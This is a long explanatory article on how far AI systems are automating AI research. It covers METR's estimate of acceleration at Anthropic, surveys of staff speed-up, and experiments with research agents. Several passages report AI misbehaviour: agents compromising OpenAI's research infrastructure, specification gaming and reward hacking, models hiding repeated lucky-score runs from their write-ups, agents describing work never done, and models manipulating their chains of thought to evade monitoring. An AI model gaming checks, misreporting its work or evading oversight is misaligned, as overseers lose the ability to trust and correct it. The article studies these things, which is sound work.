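Staff surveys can try to avoid this problem by asking about a fixed set of projects. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research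 showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions the estimate. The survey question is more useful than a count of lines of code, but to answer it people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI.

### Eight times the code, less than twice the research

Imagine a team that works on one research project at a time. Each project takes 20 working days:

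- ten days to write and fix the code;
- four days to choose the question and design the experiment;
- four days for the experiment to run;
- two days to judge the results.

The team finishes three projects and merges 3,000 lines of code in 60 days. It then starts using agents, which reduce coding time to two days per project, mostly spent reviewing the agents' code. Everything else takes as long as before, so a project now takes 12 days and the team finishes five in 60 days.

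Over the same 60 days it merges 24,000 lines, eight times as many as before, while its research output rises by two-thirds. The five projects account for 10,000 of those lines, because the agents write programs twice as long as the old ones. The other 14,000 go into dashboards, tidier versions of old tools and tests for code that rarely fails.

Faster coding can't take this team much further. Even if code appeared instantly, each project would still need ten days, and the team would finish six projects instead of three. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

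1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.5 and s is 5, which gives about 1.67. However large s becomes, the result stays below 2.

The team also needs enough chips to run five experiments in the time it used to run three. If its chips were already busy all the time, the experiments would have to queue, and the gain would be smaller. But a real team could start a second project while waiting for the first, and agents might help it design experiments and analyse the results. The speed-up could then be well above 1.67 with the same eightfold rise in code. We therefore can't convert a lab's count of lines into a research speed-up unless we know what else has become faster.

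Faster research also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. Redwood Research guesses that research labour would have to become about five times faster to double the pace of progress. METR's more direct estimate for Anthropic is that its models now improve about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

### The stage of each step

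Writing code is in stage two, according to the records, since agents do most of it and people direct and review them. Small experiments with a clear goal are also in stage two, although people often intervene in the longer ones. Choosing research questions is in stage one. Anthropic still finds "large performance gaps" in Claude's judgment about goals, and people set the priorities at OpenAI.

The work on large training runs is more evenly split between AI systems and people. Agents monitor the runs and trace faults, but people decide whether to scale a model up or stop. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In evaluation, AI systems do much of the first screening, while people judge which findings to trust. The evidence is thinnest for data preparation, because neither company gives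 a separate figure for it.

| Step | What the records show | Stage by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People set the priorities, and planning is a minimal part of agents' output at OpenAI | One |
| Writing code | Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and engineers direct and review it | Two |
| Running small experiments | Agents carry out well-defined experiments, often with some human help on longer ones | Two for well-defined work, one for the rest |
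| Preparing data and training tasks | AI takes part in most research work at Anthropic, but there is no separate figure for this step | At least one |
| Large training run | Agents watch for faults and fix some of them, and people decide whether to scale up or stop | One, with some delegated work |
| Evaluation and safety testing | AI screens results and agents' behaviour, and people decide what to trust | One, with delegated screening |
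| Release | People decide whether to deploy a model | One |

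## Has this made AI progress faster?

AI's help with research has probably made AI progress faster, at least at Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and that AI's help with research explains most of the increase. Both estimates come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR saw an unusual amount of a leading lab's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

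### How METR measured the change

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

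METR needed a single scale to compare models made years apart. A test that was hard for a 2024 model may be so easy for two 2026 models that both score 99%, which hides any difference between them. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together by finding the values that best fit the results. The method can compare models that took different tests, much as a teacher could compare two pupils who sat different exams by looking at classmates who sat both. Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

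Researchers usually look for acceleration by plotting scores against time, fitting one straight line to an earlier period and another to a later one, and dividing the second slope by the first. METR compared the period from March 2024 to October 2025 with the period after it. The index scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
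|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of analysis. A figure of 1.1 would mean that progress has hardly sped up. METR suggests two reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's models alone are the better guide.

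A single very good model can also look like a faster trend. By Anthropic's figures, AECI scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could call Mythos a one-off jump. The newest internal models make this harder to believe, because they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

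### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra, a forecaster, works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. The public evidence for what caused the acceleration is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it happened.

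The 80% refers only to the increase in pace. If we round METR's estimate to 2, an index that used to rise by 10 points a year now rises by 20. AI would account for 8 of the 10 extra points. Without its extra help, the index would still rise by 12 points a year, so that help has multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

Better training data might explain some of the change. A $10 billion industry now makes practice tasks for AI models, according to invertedpassion. An expert in company buyouts, for example, might design a simulated deal with documents, spreadsheets and a marking scheme, and labs buy such tasks by the thousand. These tasks could improve models even if AI never helped a researcher. But AI agents also help make the tasks, for instance by interviewing experts, so some of the benefit of better data may be due to AI.

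New methods invented by people can also greatly speed up progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AI systems did far less research then, so a near-doubling in the rate of progress is not enough to show that AI is helping. When Epoch AI examined four measures of progress in April 2026, three had accelerated, again mainly because of reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it mostly covers the faster period, and the recent doubling at Anthropic is in addition to that earlier rise.

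### Whether the tests measure what matters

METR's claim covers only "well-specified tasks", and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A model might become far better at fixing code that a program can check but no better at deciding which experiment to run. A company may also train its models on material that resembles the tests. A ten-point rise at the top of the index may not mean as much as a ten-point rise at the bottom, so a doubled slope doesn't mean ability doubled in any everyday sense.

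METR relied on more than the index. Cotra says the redacted material included a wide range of other evidence for acceleration. METR also runs its own tests of public models, and two weeks later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly. They added that these abilities were "getting harder to measure", so better tests may not settle the matter soon.

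Revenue offers a way to check for faster progress without relying on tests, since customers pay for models they find useful. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. These figures don't show that either company's models began to improve faster.

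### Hidden evidence and a share sale

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. It told METR it was removing details that "could accelerate other AI developers", a reasonable concern if those details describe training methods. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say where redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence well.

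The hidden evidence doesn't seem decisive. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the central estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests some disagreed. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

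Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. invertedpassion points out that the company gains from appearing to accelerate. Salvaggio describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic and says that METR has close ties to the industry. Anthropic did invite METR in, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), but METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. It does accept access and free use of AI models from the companies it studies. This is a weaker tie than a fee, though METR still needs Anthropic's consent to repeat such a study.

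Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's. In August the company reported that AI had significantly sped up research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private document's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

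Anthropic had a reason to prefer the lower description, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's share prospectus said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's view, the company appears to have crossed it already.

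METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result either. Mowshowitz says they hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. None of this replaces the missing evidence, but it makes it unlikely that METR's estimate is just a sales pitch.

### Why doubling progress takes a much larger research speed-up

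AI can speed up research, but it doesn't by itself give a company more chips or data. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares this with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. If its physicists had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time, because they would still have had to wait for uranium and plutonium. So if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made research work considerably more than twice as fast.

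Cotra estimates how much more in three steps, first separating the effects of better methods and bigger training runs, which both improve models. Suppose four of the index's original ten points a year came from growth in training compute and six from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must now supply 16 of the 20 points, so they must improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then uses a range of 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

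The second step accounts for experiments, which require chips as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so four times as much labour with the same chips only doubles the rate of discovery, and nine times as much triples it. To find better methods two to three times as fast, researchers therefore need a fourfold to ninefold speed-up in their labour.

The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner and then need more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about ten, though she thinks the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. She compares it to putting a researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This is better than having ten researchers, because ten people usually do much less than ten times as much valuable work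 in an hour as one person.

The estimate is very sensitive to these assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, thinks a speed-up of about 3.5 would be enough to double the pace. He uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute, and he leaves out Cotra's first and third steps. Redwood Research's guess of about five lies between the two estimates.

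Kwa also estimated the actual speed-up from the eightfold rise in the code that each Anthropic engineer merges. He calculates that research output would rise by a factor of about 2.8 if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else became faster. He lowers this to about 2.5, mainly because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the figure falls to about two. His estimate covers only coding agents in the second quarter of 2026, so AI help with other work, or better models since then, would raise it.

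Other estimates from 2026 were much lower than Cotra's. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Greenblatt estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, and that this made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Either AI became far more helpful over the following months, or at least one of these estimates is very inaccurate.

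### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people have badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed before. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. This made the two groups of tasks roughly comparable, so a difference in working time would show the effect of AI.

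Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

Developers never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they have to guess. They may also mistake easier work for faster work, since waiting for an AI system and correcting its code can take longer than writing the code themselves but feel less tiring. Kwa adds that some of the developers had little experience with AI tools, which partly explains the slowdown but doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. He suspects that Anthropic's staff may spend more time on coding than the research needs, because writing code with AI is often fun.

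Counting work that people wouldn't have done by hand also inflates the estimates, as with the 800 fixes at Anthropic. Kwa mentions a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, one of several things METR staff wouldn't have written by hand.

In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their estimated 12-fold speed-up would fall to eightfold, which is still huge. But the error could easily be larger now, because it gets harder to imagine doing the work without AI as AI does more of it.

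Surveys can also have more ordinary faults. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Redwood Research later asked the company what exactly it had asked in the survey that produced a median estimate of four, and how long people had spent answering.

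The 2025 trial doesn't show how much today's much better tools help, and METR has struggled to repeat it. In August 2025 it began a new trial with more developers and newer tools, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the results an unreliable signal. Developers held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said "my head's going to explode if I try to do too much" the old way (METR, 2026). The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the trial may well have understated AI's benefit.

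In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers reported an average speed-up of about two times, but this figure is also self-estimated. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, in which it hopes more developers will follow the rules.

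## Can AI systems do AI research without human direction?

AI agents can do some kinds of AI research for days without help if people choose the goal and provide an automatic way to score the results. When agents must also decide which experiments would answer a question, experts have mostly rejected their work. No test so far has covered all of stage three, because people have always chosen at least the topic.

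### Raising an automatic score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, was an early success. A language model suggests changes to a program, a test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and it sped up part of the code that trains them, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. So an AI system was already helping to train its successors in 2025, but the gain was small and people had picked the target.

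In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small chatbot, trains it for exactly five minutes, tests how well the chatbot predicts unfamiliar text, and keeps the change if the score improves. The agent is not allowed to change the data or Karpathy's written instructions. *Part III: From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist*, an online guide to automated research, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. These worked in combination and helped a larger model too, reducing the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, but each took only five minutes of computing and none of Karpathy's time.

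The speed-ups in Anthropic's optimisation test, which rose from about threefold to about 52-fold within a year, are far larger than AlphaEvolve's speed-up of the code that trains Gemini. The starting code probably explains much of the difference. Engineers had already spent years tuning Gemini's training code, so AlphaEvolve had much less waste to remove. Even so, the rise in Anthropic's test is good evidence that Claude has become better at optimisation.

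Contests in which people have already competed hard leave less room for easy gains. The blog post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a race to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the human record by 7.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat it. But people had to regrade much of Fable 5's work because it often satisfied the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose.

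Prime Intellect, a company that runs AI research agents, set up a similar race with a small language model. It cut off the agents' internet access because it suspected that earlier agents had paid too much attention to other people's published changes. The models behind the agents differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None came up with a fundamentally new method.

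People have found deeper improvements to the same software. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, another blog post, gives the example of Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. It cut the training time in the public contest by 21% in October 2024. The post also describes an AI system that wrote chip code more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Experts called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Results on MLS-Bench, a set of 140 tasks that call for better machine-learning methods, have also been discouraging, according to 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026).

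Gains on a small model may also not carry over to a large one. In the Anthropic safety project whose results did not transfer cleanly, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. On a scale from 0 (no gain) to 1 (the strong model's full potential), human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies reached 0.97 in another five. The experiments used models with at most four billion weights. When Anthropic applied the best method to its production model, the effect vanished, according to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*. Karpathy's gains did carry over, but only from one small model to a somewhat larger one.

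### Agents that improve research agents

A better research agent could help every later project, not just one model as a better training recipe does. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, tried to build such an agent automatically. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes their system, AIDE².

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target score, with a fixed dollar budget per task. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and results and rewrites the code. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better on data that the research agent never sees. The language models and the budget stay the same, so any gain must come from the code around the models.

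In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. Two repeat runs kept only two and four rewrites, so the process worked again, but its results varied.

The original agent always built on its best solution and reread its whole history at every step. The final agent tries several strategies in parallel and reads a short summary instead, which typically makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. These are sensible changes that an engineer might have made. The outer agent also added a rule against choosing lucky scores, but the rule never affected a choice in the later tests.

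The gains carried over to new tasks. Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites, including one on weather forecasting, and it matched or beat the production agent on all of them. An agent from halfway through the run beat the final agent on two of the four, so the later rewrites didn't help everywhere. The final agent also did less reward hacking (raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure). On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the production agent.

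It is less clear whether the gains made later rounds of improvement more productive. Each accepted rewrite of the research agent built on the one before, but Weco's production agent wrote all 99 rewrites and did not itself change. Liu and colleagues' definition of RSI requires the improver itself to improve, so this is repeated improvement rather than RSI.

Weco tested the missing step in what it calls an ignition test. It put the agent discovered halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent, giving each three runs of 50 rewrites. The discovered agent's average final grade was 0.780, and the production agent's was 0.782. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rewrites and the production agent after about 40, but results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. More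 runs would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent is better at making the next one.

### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test in which AI models had to come up with a research idea as well as carry it out (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

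Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. If the existing technique produced a model that solved 40 problems out of 100 and the human technique raised this to 60, Sol's technique would reach 43 and Fable 5's would stay at about 40. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its technique made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI accounted for this and excluded gains that broke the terms of the task.

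Sol's ideas were weak, since even its small gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. The experiments and the reporting were poor too. When they made little progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless technique more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but either way a person would have to check every result. (How much such checks slow research down is a separate question.)

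Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but their training data probably included the paper. Astra searched the starting code for the name of the human technique, then got the highest score by rebuilding part of that technique without mentioning where the idea came from. Its score is therefore poor evidence that it can invent anything comparable.

A shortage of good ideas can't fully explain the newer models' remaining failures. Fable 5.1 tried to build the human technique, which was known to work, but gave up after several bad results. Even when Epoch AI gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model didn't match the published score. Turning an idea into a working method also takes skill, including the ability to tell whether a bad result comes from a wrong idea or only from faulty code.

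The comparison is also harsh on the models in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already succeeded. Many human teams with the same problem and computing time would presumably have found nothing as good. To measure how far the models are from typical researchers, Epoch AI would need to give people the same task and budget.

### Answering an open question

Even in Epoch AI's test, the agents had a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a target in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the answers as they would a submission to a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions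 from tables is given data unlike the data it has learned from.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the table paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas.

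The agents ran into trouble when they chose experiments to test those hypotheses. They used small data sets that were artificial or hand-picked, got weak results and dropped good ideas too soon. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The table agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried nothing fundamentally new in the remaining 110 hours.

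The table agent also interpreted its results poorly. After failing to build a detector, it argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called "a huge leap". The reporting was honest, however. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agent in charge caught all five cases in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The main fault in the reporting was prose so dense and full of qualifications that the graders struggled to understand the work.

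The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft over about 15 rounds and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

A repeat of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software went wrong in much the same way. Sol did find real-world data to test its ideas on, but it spent all $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little to develop its best candidate. The failures are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or one set of tools.

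Two questions are a very small sample, though. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Several of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have published the expert reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

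A larger test in the natural sciences and machine learning had a similar result. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose a total of 15 follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

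GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. None of the other agents' papers passed. A paper fails the check if it fails any single item. Astra also graded all the papers, so it may have been lenient with its own.

Some AI-written papers have fared better with conference reviewers. Sakana AI's AI Scientist wrote three papers for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference review is a very noisy test. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

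| Test | What people supplied | Budget | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Training code and a score | Two days, 700 short runs | The original training code | 20 improvements, which carried over to a larger model |
| AIDE² | A research agent and tasks to grade it on | Eight days, 99 rewrites | An agent that people had developed for two years | Matched or beaten on four new benchmarks |
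| Epoch AI's test | A goal and a technique to beat | 3,000 chip-hours per model | An unseen human technique | 15% of its gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Six days and $3,000 of model use, plus chips | The standard of a leading conference | Two rejections |
| Lee and colleagues | A research direction and conditions for success | No time limit | The scientists' conditions | None of 135 papers met them all |

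### Is research judgment missing or just late?

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan lean toward the view that agents lack research judgment and that better engineering won't supply it. They expect agents to speed up progress wherever a program can measure success, such as in making models cheaper to run, but doubt that this will lead to broad RSI. Agents do worse as people give them less guidance, which fits this view.

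The newest models still fall short. In November 2026, five models missed the target on FrontierML, a set of 25 machine-learning problems for which agents design their own experiments and measures of success, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

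The other reading is that research judgment is improving as coding did, only later. In *Import AI 468*, Clark tracks scores on PostTrainBench, which gives an AI system ten hours and one chip to improve a small language model. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026, against a human baseline of 51.1%. An agent has to choose its own data and training methods to do well, so the rise probably reflects some improvement in judgment. But PostTrainBench provides a goal and automatic scoring, both of which open-ended research lacks.

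The same results suggest that tests can underestimate a model. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% with ordinary tools and 44.7% with specialised research software from the startup Intology. Better tools might also help with open-ended research, though Kirgis and colleagues had little success when they asked Fable 5 to improve their tools.

Outsiders may not see the best that labs can do. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their main tests because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limit may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of Luna from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' abilities and safety doesn't mention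 Sol's role in Luna's training, so outsiders can't tell how much people helped.

Some weaknesses that looked fundamental have also turned out to be temporary. Kirgis and colleagues compare their agents' failure to change course with a test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, kept notes and got no better. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou has since found that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games. Players quickly learn whether a strategy worked, while researchers may wait months, so this is only modest evidence about research.

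A company might also be able to train a model's judgment by rewarding it for work that satisfies AI reviewers, if those reviewers can reliably recognise bad research. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected two papers that deserved it, but they never had to judge a good one, so they may reject almost everything.

Research judgment is therefore a weakness of the agents in these tests. There are signs that it is improving, but the evidence doesn't show how fast. Lee and colleagues gave the same problems to several generations of models, and the newer ones passed the integrity check more often. But a paper can pass that check and still reflect poor judgment, and no model met all the scientists' conditions. Epoch AI plans to repeat its tests with newer models, as do Kirgis and colleagues. Both will need new questions each time, since a model may learn the answers to the old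 ones once the papers are public.

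## When do lab leaders and internal memos say AI will build its own successor?

The AI company leaders who have given dates mostly point to 2027 or 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Many other widely quoted statements either give no date or describe something well short of full autonomy.

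### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself deadlines of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The company has since announced that it met the first deadline, based on its own definition and assessment. It reports "strong progress" towards the second. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, says the planned researcher would choose its own questions and run its own experiments with less human supervision.

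"Less" could mean many different amounts. If a committee of researchers still cancelled two of the system's 50 projects a month, OpenAI could fairly call the system an automated researcher, but it wouldn't be in stage three unless the committee had become unnecessary.

A deadline also differs from a forecast, because a company may try to hurry its staff by setting a deadline it will probably miss. OpenAI's two deadlines are 18 months apart. In that time it has to get from agents that carry out assigned tasks to agents that choose good tasks themselves, and choosing tasks is what agents have done worst at in tests so far.

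OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on the day the company announced its intern. He writes that internal results give him a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". If development continues on its current path, he expects the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development". He gives no year or probability and doesn't describe the internal results. His wording also fits a gradual change that could go on for years before people became unnecessary.

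The essay gives more detail about why OpenAI is heading this way. Pachocki sees automated research as another way to turn compute into intelligence, as larger training runs already do, and believes OpenAI must pursue it to stay at the frontier. He thinks the company could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but it gives priority to RSI and automated research on alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards), which it considers more urgent.

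Pachocki also says that AI models are becoming harder to monitor, which could delay the process. OpenAI looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But models now mix this reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, have become better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing any of it down. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far developers trust their monitoring. The date of stage three therefore depends partly on what labs decide, since a lab whose AI could run the research in 2028 might wait because it couldn't tell what the AI was doing.

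### Anthropic's dates

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the point at which one generation of AI autonomously builds the next "may be only 1–2 years away", which would be between January 2027 and January 2028. But he said only that this was possible, so he would not have been wrong if it took until 2030.

Clark's prediction is easier to test. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that by the end of 2028, it is more likely than not that someone could tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do so completely autonomously. That would be stage three, at least for one generation. The forecast doesn't cover whether the successor could do the same, or do it faster, although Clark expects the trend to accelerate.

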